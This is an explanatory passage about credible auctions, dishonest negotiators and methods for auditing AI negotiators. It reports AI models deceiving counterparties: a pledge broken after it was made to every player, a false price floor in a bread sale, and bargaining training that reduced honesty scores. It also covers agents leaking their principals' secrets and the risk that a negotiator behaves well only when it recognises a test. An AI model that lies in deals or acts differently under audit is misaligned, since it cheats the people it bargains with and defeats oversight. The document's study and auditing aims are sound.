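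The auctioneer can still submit fake bids in the first round and open only the useful ones. Suppose one real buyer has a value equally likely to be 1 or 2. An honest auctioneer earns 1 on average. A dishonest one commits to a fake bid of 2. If the buyer bids 2, the auctioneer opens the fake bid and charges 2 (the real buyer wins ties). If the buyer bids 1, the auctioneer leaves the fake bid sealed and charges 1. It therefore earns 1.5 on average. To prevent this, Ferreira and Weinberg add a fine for unopened bids, payable to the winner. With a fine of 1, the dishonest auctioneer earns 2 half the time and nothing the other half, so it does no better than an honest one.

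Because the auctioneer relays all the messages, it can also run the first round on a different schedule for each bidder. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2024) describes an auctioneer who tells one bidder at 10:00 that the first round is over and asks that bidder to reveal their bid at 10:10. A second bidder believes the first round lasts until 11:00. At 10:20 the auctioneer sends the second bidder a commitment from an invented rival, based on the first bidder's bid.

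Their solution is a broadcast channel, such as a public blockchain, where everyone receives every message at the same time and the auctioneer can't delay or delete any of them. The auction then runs as follows:

1. Each bidder broadcasts a commitment to a bid and deposits collateral.
2. The auctioneer broadcasts that the first round is over.
3. Each bidder broadcasts their bid and random number, and everyone checks them against the commitment.
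4. The highest opened bid wins if it exceeds the reserve price. The winner pays the second-highest opened bid or the reserve price, whichever is larger.
5. Bidders who opened their bids get their collateral back. The winner receives the collateral of those who didn't.

The auctioneer must now submit every fake bid before any real bid is opened. The commitments must also be impossible to alter without reading them, or the auctioneer could turn a sealed 10 into a sealed 9. A fake bid that is made without seeing the real bids and later opened only acts as a higher reserve price, which can't help an auctioneer who has already set the best reserve. The only remaining temptation is to leave fake bids unopened, but the auctioneer loses collateral by doing so.

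Whether collateral deters enough depends on how rare very high values are. If values have a known maximum, collateral above that maximum works. Otherwise the test is based on the virtual value, *x* − (1 − *F*(*x*))/*f*(*x*), where *F*(*x*) is the probability that a bidder's value is at most *x* and *f*(*x*) is the probability density at *x*. Values are α-strongly regular if the virtual value rises by at least α whenever *x* rises by 1. A larger α means high values are rarer.

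| How fast high values become rare | Auctioneer relays the commitments | Bidders broadcast them |
|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as in an exponential distribution (α of 1 or more) | Credible | Credible |
| More slowly, for example if the share of bidders above a value falls by three quarters when the value doubles (α = 0.5) | Not always credible | Credible with enough collateral |
| More slowly still, for example if that share only halves (α = 0) | Not credible | Not credible |

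With an α of at least 1, collateral equal to the reserve price is enough. With an α of 0.5, Chitra and colleagues' formula gives eight times the reserve price times the number of bidders. Ten people bidding for an item with a reserve price of 100 would each have to deposit 8,000. Chitra and colleagues acknowledge that large collateral is a limitation. When α is 0, an auctioneer can plant fake bids so high that it rarely forfeits anything on them, and no amount of collateral prevents this.

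### When the seller's cost is also private

Akbarpour and Li assume that bidders know the right reserve price. But most sellers have private information about what the item is worth to them, and *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the revenue-maximizing first-price auction is then not credible.

In their example, with the figures multiplied by 30, two bidders each value an item at 30 or 60 with equal probability, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 21. A seller with no cost should set a reserve price of 30, at which a bidder with a value of 60 bids 50. A seller with a cost of 21 should set a reserve price of 60. Suppose the seller has no cost and the first bidder has just bid 50. If the seller is honest, it earns 50 whatever the second bidder does. If it tells the second bidder that the reserve price is 60, it has an even chance of selling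 for 60 and can otherwise sell to the first bidder for 50, so it expects to earn 55. The second bidder can't detect the lie, because a seller with a cost of 21 would have set the same reserve price.

Banchio and colleagues prove that with private costs, no static auction is both credible and best for the seller, though the ascending auction still can be. The Dutch auction, where the price falls until somebody takes the item, may not be credible, because once all but one bidder have declined, the seller can quietly lower the reserve price for the last one, who still thinks there are rivals. They contrast this with *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024), where the Dutch auction is the only revenue-maximizing auction that is strongly proof against an auctioneer's fake bids.

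Publicly announcing the reserve price makes the first-price auction credible again, although the seller could still make a deal with one bidder before the announcement. The announcement discloses very little, since no bids become public.

*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the trilemma that goes beyond single items to markets where buyers share limited capacity, such as computing services bought by the AI agents on people's phones. In the paper's sample markets, the operator gained little by cheating. The overcharging used in the proof was worth less than 0.02% of the total value created, and inventing buyers was worth between 0.9% and 2.2%. Cheating undetected therefore doesn't always gain the operator much, though the second-price auctioneer gained a lot by charging 9 instead of 5.

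Lovén and colleagues propose using public broadcast or commitments, or keeping buyers' payments away from the operator so that it has no reason to cheat. This last approach fails if the operator owns even a small stake in whoever receives the payments.

### From auctions to haggling

A negotiator can say many more things when haggling, and plenty of them have innocent explanations. Suppose the seller in the price example has one item left. The buyer who values it at 70 has offered 65, but the seller tells the buyer who values it at 100 that somebody has offered 95. The second buyer can't rule this out from its own messages. If it believes the claim and offers 96, the lie earns the seller about 30.

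The parties can detect more if they compare what they saw. Akbarpour and Li extend their model to groups of bidders who do this after the auction. The auctioneer then needs a single explanation that fits everything a group has seen, so sharing never makes cheating easier. But the second-price auction becomes credible only if all the bidders share, because the auctioneer can attribute a fake bid to any bidder who doesn't.

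| What the negotiator says | What comparing notes can reveal |
|---|---|
| "Another buyer has offered 95" | A lie, if every possible buyer takes part |
| "The other tenant has already signed" | A lie, as soon as Anna and Ben talk |
| "Nobody pays less than you" | A lie, if somebody who pays less takes part |
| "I can't go above 11" | Nothing, unless another party heard a different figure |
| "The other tenant is sure to leave" | Only that both tenants heard the same prediction |

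Anna and Ben have an advantage because they know there are only two of them. The buyer who hears about the offer of 95 doesn't know how many other buyers exist, and an AI system could easily invent one with a name and a plausible email address. A list of genuine parties would help that buyer more than a chance to talk to one of them.

A negotiator can also avoid contradictions by telling everyone the same lie. If the landlord tells both tenants that the site is worth only 13, their notes will match. Comparing notes is therefore more useful against lies about the other parties than against lies about the negotiator itself.

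Sharing also has drawbacks. Bidders who can confer may agree to keep their bids low, which is why many procurement auctions forbid them to confer. Competitors may not want to reveal what they offered, and a buyer might lie to a rival about its offer. Like late disclosure, sharing offers after signing may come too late.

A party that deals with the same negotiator repeatedly may be able to detect cheating without seeing anyone else's messages. Suppose an honest second-highest bid would come within 10% of the winner's bid one time in ten. The chance of honest bids coming that close in five wins in a row is 1 in 100,000. Akbarpour and Li suggest that advertisers could detect cheating with statistics like these, since they take part in online auctions constantly. This test wouldn't work for someone selling a house, who gets only one observation.

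### When there is no promise to break

The analogy with auctions has a serious weakness, because a safe deviation departs from promised rules and a haggler usually hasn't promised any. Akbarpour and Li draw the same distinction between their model and models of bargaining. An auctioneer who promises a first-price auction has to stop after collecting the bids. Without any promise, the auctioneer could use what it learned from them to start again.

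*Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers what happens without an enforceable rule. People talk privately with a digital platform, perhaps in ordinary language, and the platform then picks one of them and names a price. Suppose two bidders have values between 0 and 10, all equally likely, and expect a first-price auction. Each would bid half their value. A platform that receives a bid of 5 can infer that the bidder's value is 10 and ask for 10. The bidder may have planned to pay no more than 5, but refusing a price of 9.90 would give up a gain of 0.10, so the plan isn't believable.

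Bidders who foresee this have good reason to say less. For a single bidder, Sornwanee proves that the platform will charge 5 whatever the bidder says, so the conversation reveals nothing that affects the price. The case is similar to that of the buyers who all plead poverty equally often. The proof doesn't cover several bidders, so it is unclear how much they could safely reveal. It also assumes that bidders understand how the platform will use what they say, which is optimistic for people chatting with a persuasive AI system.

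A credible procedure is not necessarily fair. Banchio and colleagues point out that a seller can credibly approach buyers one at a time, offering each a single take-it-or-leave-it price, and that these prices can differ. The prices of 100, 70 and 40 in the price example don't break any promise either.

A party can turn some of the negotiator's claims into promises. Anna could insist on a contract that is void unless Ben had signed before her. The buyer who hears about the rival offer of 95 could ask the seller to promise a refund if no such offer existed. If the seller refuses, the buyer has a reason to doubt the claim. But somebody would still have to look at the seller's other conversations, because the buyer's own messages will never show whether the offer was real.

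## Auditing the negotiator's separate communications

Suppose the law gives an auditor every message between the landlord and each tenant, along with the offers, signatures and dates. Anna and Ben have each seen their own half of this record, but only the auditor and the landlord have both halves. The auditor might be a regulator, an accounting firm or another AI system. Auditing thousands of conversations would almost certainly require software to read them.

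An auditor can look for contradictions between what the negotiator told different parties and compare its statements with known facts. The auditor can also test whether offers follow the parties' reservation values more closely than costs, and repeat a negotiation with one trait of the party changed.

### Stories that don't match

The landlord tells Anna on Monday that Ben has signed and tells Ben on Tuesday that Anna has, but the first recorded signature is from Wednesday. To find such contradictions, the auditor lists every claim about another party with its recipient and time, then compares the claims with each other and with the record. The times matter because "Ben hasn't signed" on Monday and "Ben has signed" on Thursday can both be true.

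This check exposes many of the safe deviations that individual parties can't detect, but it misses a lie told to everyone. In Village Commons, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 made the same pledge to all five other players and then broke it. Those five conversations match, so an auditor would have to compare the pledge with what the model contributed.

### Statements against the facts

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a study of how honestly language models bargain, used a language model for this kind of checking. Each of five models bargained against a copy of itself in 320 negotiations over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller named prices at the same time and sent a message. In some negotiations, one side knew both reservation values, while the other knew only a range for its opponent's.

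GPT-5.2, also one of the five negotiators, then read each transcript alongside both sides' true reservation values. It rated how honest the informed side was about its own limit, from 0 for an outright lie to 4 for helping the other side at its own expense. A 1 meant misleading but technically true, and a 2 meant keeping quiet without misleading anyone. When only one side was informed, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model.

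In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, Claude Opus 4.7 was selling a loaf of bread and would have accepted as little as $1.32. The judge gave it a 0 after it told the buyer that $1.50 barely covered its flour and time, and later that it couldn't go below $2.30.

Misleading the buyer did not seem to help informed sellers, who got only 28% to 42% of the surplus because they conceded toward the low prices that uninformed buyers named. Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward equal to its share of the surplus and no term for deception. Training it as a buyer moved prices in its favor by about 45% of the surplus and lowered its honesty score by about 0.35. Training it as a seller lowered the score by 0.44 with one training method and 0.72 with another. With the second method, the average price was above the buyer's reservation value,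 so buyers lost money on average.

The lower scores may partly reflect harder bargaining. In one example, the untrained model offered a bag of salt for $5.50 and promised a fair price, and the judge gave it a 2. In the same situation, a trained copy opened with almost the same bland message but asked for $7.00, which was above the buyer's limit of $6.17, and the judge gave it a 0. That negotiation went to a second round, so a later message might explain the score. But Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that the problem shows up in the offers while the language stays bland. An auditor would want to score false statements and high prices separately, because they have different remedies.

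The bluff about $2.30 in the study is also the kind of lie that matters least for an audit, because a rule like the one for lawyers would allow it. To detect false claims about other parties, an auditor needs different facts, such as signature dates and the bids the seller actually received, which are often easier to establish than anyone's true limit.

### Secrets that reach the wrong conversation

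When one AI acts for several people, an auditor also has to check whether it has passed on something it should have kept back. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, measure such leaks for agents that represent one person against an outsider. A second model, which cannot see the person's private information, reads the agent's reply and tries to reconstruct that information. A judge then scores how much of each secret it recovered. The leakage score is

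*L* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ runs from 0 (nothing recovered) to 1 (everything), and the weight *w*ᵢ is 1, 2 or 3 depending on how much harm the secret could do. Suppose a renter's agent is protecting her budget, with a weight of 3, and her moving date, with a weight of 1. If the reader recovers two thirds of the information about the budget and nothing about the date, leakage is about 50%.

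Llama-3.1-8B, an older open model, had a leakage score of 37%. Even GPT-5.5 disclosed a renter's budget and lease constraints in one negotiation. Training cut leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in two 8-billion-parameter models, but the training reward and the test used much the same measure, so some of that gain may not carry over to other ways of extracting secrets.

The method could be adapted to the siblings who share an assistant. An auditor could give a fresh model only the sister's conversation and ask it to guess the least her brother would accept. If its guesses across many families are much better than those of a model that sees only the value of the house, the assistant is revealing what the brothers would accept. A landlord's AI, by contrast, has no reason to tell Ben what Anna would accept. It uses her figure to make its own offers, so the auditor has to look for signs of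 that in the offers.

### Offers that follow reservation values

Suppose supplying the three buyers in the price example costs 10, 30 and 20. One seller sets each price by adding 20 to the cost. Another asks each buyer for 90% of what it thinks that buyer would pay.

| Buyer's value | Cost of supply | Price at cost plus 20 | Price at 90% of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| 70 | 30 | 50 | 63 |
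| 40 | 20 | 40 | 36 |

Both sellers charge three different prices, but only the second seller's prices follow the buyers' values. With enough sales, an auditor could estimate how much the price rises with value at a fixed cost, and with cost at a fixed value.

The auditor first needs to know how much each buyer would be willing to pay. Buyers sometimes state this, and a negotiator that uses ordinary software to set prices may store its own estimates. Those estimates are the best evidence, because a negotiator that wrongly thinks a buyer would pay 80 will base its offer on 80.

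The auditor's sample needs to include refused offers as well as completed sales. Suppose values and prices are each spread evenly between 0 and 100, independently of each other. Buyers accept only prices below their value, so the correlation between price and value among completed sales will be 0.5. An auditor who looked only at those sales would wrongly accuse a seller of tailoring prices that were set at random. Mixing different goods can also produce a misleading correlation, because people value a car more than a bicycle and pay more for it.

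Divide-and-conquer offers need a more careful definition of value. Anna and Ben have identical leases worth 10, but Anna is offered 10 and Ben is offered 2. Each offer matches the value to that tenant of staying, given the other tenant's choice.

### Three offers are not enough

If the link between offers and reservation values is weak, an auditor needs a lot of offers to find it. For a correlation *r*, the approximate number is

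*n* = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(*r*)]²,

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real link. For a correlation of 0.2, artanh(*r*) is about 0.203, so the auditor needs about 194 offers. A negotiation with three parties supplies three, if each party gets one offer.

| True correlation | Offers needed | Three-party negotiations needed |
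|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 | 261 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 3 |

If the seller in the original price example asks 85, 70 and 35, its offers have a correlation of 0.97 with the buyers' values. This is weak evidence of tailoring, because three offers unrelated to those values would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in seven. With only three offers, the correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level.

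A correlation of 0.2, as in the table, means that differences in reservation values account for only 4% of the variation in offers. A superhuman negotiator that pushed everybody to their limit would produce a correlation near 1, which an auditor could detect from a handful of negotiations. Mild exploitation and exploitation in one-time deals are harder to detect. An auditor would have plenty of data on a firm that negotiates with thousands of customers a week, but not on a landlord that buys out one house.

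The formula also assumes that offers are independent. Offers in the same negotiation usually aren't, because what the landlord pays Anna affects what Ben will accept. A real audit would therefore need more than 65 negotiations to detect a correlation of 0.2.

### The same cart at the same time

Repeating the negotiation with one thing changed avoids some of these problems. In September 2025 a think tank, a consumer organization and a nonprofit news outlet ran a similar test on Instacart, a US grocery delivery platform. In 2022 Instacart had bought Eversight, a company whose software let shops run price experiments.

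Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests in which volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store into their Instacart carts at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. The tests covered three Safeway and two Target stores in four cities. Everyone chose pickup or gave the store's own address, so that delivery distance couldn't affect the price. Of 437 participants, 193 supplied records complete enough to use.

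About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Whole baskets differed by about 7%. Most shoppers fell into groups that saw identical prices for everything, and one Target store had seven such groups.

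Groundwork Collaborative then checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart explained who paid more, and found no meaningful link. That fits Instacart's reply that it assigned customers to prices at random and used no personal data in the experiments. However, a sample of 193 people is only about large enough to detect a correlation of 0.2, so the check could have missed a weaker link. The test of past use was weaker still, because the researchers hadn't asked the Safeway shoppers about it. Instacart also said that food brands using its advertising service might use behavioral data to decide on discounts.

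The shoppers' screenshots also appeared to contradict each other. Everyone at one Safeway saw ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the crossed-out original price was $5.29 for some and $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 for others. All four original prices could be accurate if the experiments had previously set different regular prices for different customers.

The price differences themselves are not in doubt, but Instacart disputed the most widely quoted figure, that they could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. Customer Experience Dive quotes the company calling this figure "wildly misleading" because it projected the results for one atypical basket over a whole year. The objection has some merit, because if the assignment was random and temporary, a family would pay more for some things and less for others, and much of the difference would cancel out.

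The investigation led Instacart to end all item price tests, which it announced on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after publication. Two families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same store would see the same prices. Shops could still charge different prices at different branches. *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* reports that the company told Consumer Reports it would continue to test promotions and discounts, so a shop could still test different discounts on different customers.

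The volunteers differed in many ways, so comparing them didn't quite isolate the effect of one trait. An auditor with access to the negotiator's software could isolate it better. The auditor could take the record of a real negotiation up to just before an offer, delete the line in which the buyer says she needs the item by Friday, and have the software produce its offer again. If its offers for the same record vary with a standard deviation of 10, about 63 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5. Because the auditor can replay one decision as often as necessary, this also avoids the sample-size problem for a landlord that buys out only one house.

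### Proof of the signal and proof of the rule

Instacart said it assigned prices at random, which was a claim about the rule its software followed. Screenshots can cast doubt on such a claim but can't settle it. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models what happens when a seller can prove such claims to a buyer's software. The paper is purely theoretical, but it makes a distinction that matters for what an auditor should certify.

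One kind of proof concerns the signal, which is the evidence the seller's pricing agent received about the item's value. The other concerns execution, or whether the agent followed the rule the seller had promised.

Suppose a buyer thinks a machine is equally likely to be worth 40 or 80 to her business, so she will pay up to 60. The seller has data on similar businesses showing that it would be worth 80. If the seller can't prove this, it can still sell her the machine for 60, and she gains 20. If an auditor certifies the data, she will pay up to 80, so the seller can raise the price and take her whole gain, even though the sale would have gone ahead without the certificate.

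Suppose the seller has promised to leave every buyer 10% of the estimated value. An auditor who reruns the pricing rule on the recorded inputs can certify that the seller kept its promise. This protects buyers from being charged more than the promise allows. It can also help the seller, because a buyer who fears a trick may tell her software to refuse anything but an excellent deal. In one of Xie's numerical examples, proof that the seller executed the promised rule leads the buyer to lower the share of value she insists on from 25% to 5%, while the seller commits to lower prices that more buyers accept. The seller's payoff rises by about 29% before the cost of the proof.

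Proof of execution doesn't settle disagreements about value, though. If the seller estimates a buyer's value at 80 and leaves her 10% of it, it asks for 72. If her own software estimates her value at 70 and also insists on keeping 10%, it will pay no more than 63. The sale fails even though both sides followed the same fair-sounding rule.

The audit also does not show that the rule is fair. If a seller promised to charge every buyer exactly what it thinks they would pay, and did so, the auditor would have to certify that it had kept its promise.

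Sellers also have the wrong incentives when they decide what to prove. Xie shows that a seller may buy too little proof of restraint, because it ignores the trouble such proof saves buyers, and too much proof that justifies higher prices. This is a good reason for a regulator, rather than the negotiator, to decide what the auditor examines.

### How an audit can fail

The record may be incomplete, because the landlord could telephone Ben or have a relative pass on a message. A favor in some other deal, which can also defeat a comparison of contracts under an MFN clause, would be missing too. If the parties keep their own copies, the auditor can find messages that the negotiator has deleted or altered, but the copies won't include the telephone call. Xie wants records from both sides for a different reason. One side's records aren't enough to distinguish an honest disagreement about value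 from a buyer's mistake or a seller's opportunism.

A negotiator can mislead people with true statements by choosing which ones to make. Suppose ten similar flats have sold for between 50 and 90, with an average of 70. An agent could tell the buyer about only the three highest prices, which average 85, and the seller about only the three lowest, which average 55, without saying anything false. The auditor can find this by comparing what the agent told each side with everything it knew. But no conversation can include every fact, so someone has to judge which omissions were unfair.

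Offers may differ for good reasons, such as how far away a buyer lives, how much they order or how likely they are to pay on time. These reasons can be correlated with buyers' reservation values. A buyer in a remote village costs more to supply and has fewer shops to choose from, so a higher price might reflect either the supply cost or the lack of alternatives. If nearly all remote buyers have few alternatives, even a large sample won't separate the two explanations. Replaying the negotiation with only the delivery cost changed might distinguish them.

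The system may behave differently under test. An invented buyer has no purchase history and may write unlike a customer, and the negotiator's software could respond to those differences without being designed to. If it can recognize tests, it could also treat test buyers well and everybody else as before. Auditors should check live conversations as well. If false claims about rival bids appear in one in a hundred test conversations but eight in a hundred live ones, auditors who relied on the tests alone would underestimate the problem.

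An auditor less capable than the negotiator may not be able to tell a good argument from manipulation. Suppose the seller convinces a buyer who values an item at 70 that it is worth 85. The seller may have pointed out, correctly, that the item lasts ten years, or it may have worked on her fear of looking cheap. The auditor might find both approaches reasonable. It would also have a large number of claims to check. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, so a thousand conversations would contain about 37,000. Software can check many of those against the facts, but a negotiator can manipulate a buyer with accurate claims. The auditor could ask buyers a month later what the item is worth to them. A sharp drop would be suspicious, though people also forget good arguments.

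The negotiator's stated reasoning is imperfect evidence. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had each model write a private note on its strategy before every message, which the judge didn't see. In one note, Opus wrote that it would name a price of $2.30 to signal that a deal was close. It then told the bread buyer that it couldn't go below that price. This note is quite strong evidence that the stated limit was a tactic. An innocent note is much weaker evidence, because a model may leave out what actually influenced its offer. If the model writes that the price reflects delivery costs, the auditor can change those costs, replay the decision and see whether the price changes.

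The auditor can make mistakes as well. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested software that checks agents' messages against the rules of a negotiation before delivering them. When they reviewed their results, they found that errors in the program reading the transcripts had made unstructured negotiations look less successful than they were. Checking messages before delivery could stop a false claim before Anna signs, but a faulty check could also block an honest offer.

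Finally, the auditor will hold everyone's reservation values. In the price example, that list is worth up to 70 to the seller. With thousands of buyers, it would be valuable enough to steal or to bribe someone for. Like a mediator, the auditor should have no stake in the deals, and it should delete the values afterward. Its published findings could also leak the values, but the test that Huang and colleagues use on agents' replies would work on a draft audit report.

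Sometimes the auditor doesn't need to see the values. Xie describes a protocol in which a buyer's software commits to a maximum price in advance, and the protocol then reports whether an offer exceeded it without revealing the maximum. But a yes or no for each offer wouldn't let an auditor measure how closely offers follow values. To measure that, somebody has to see the numbers or run the calculation on data that nobody can read.
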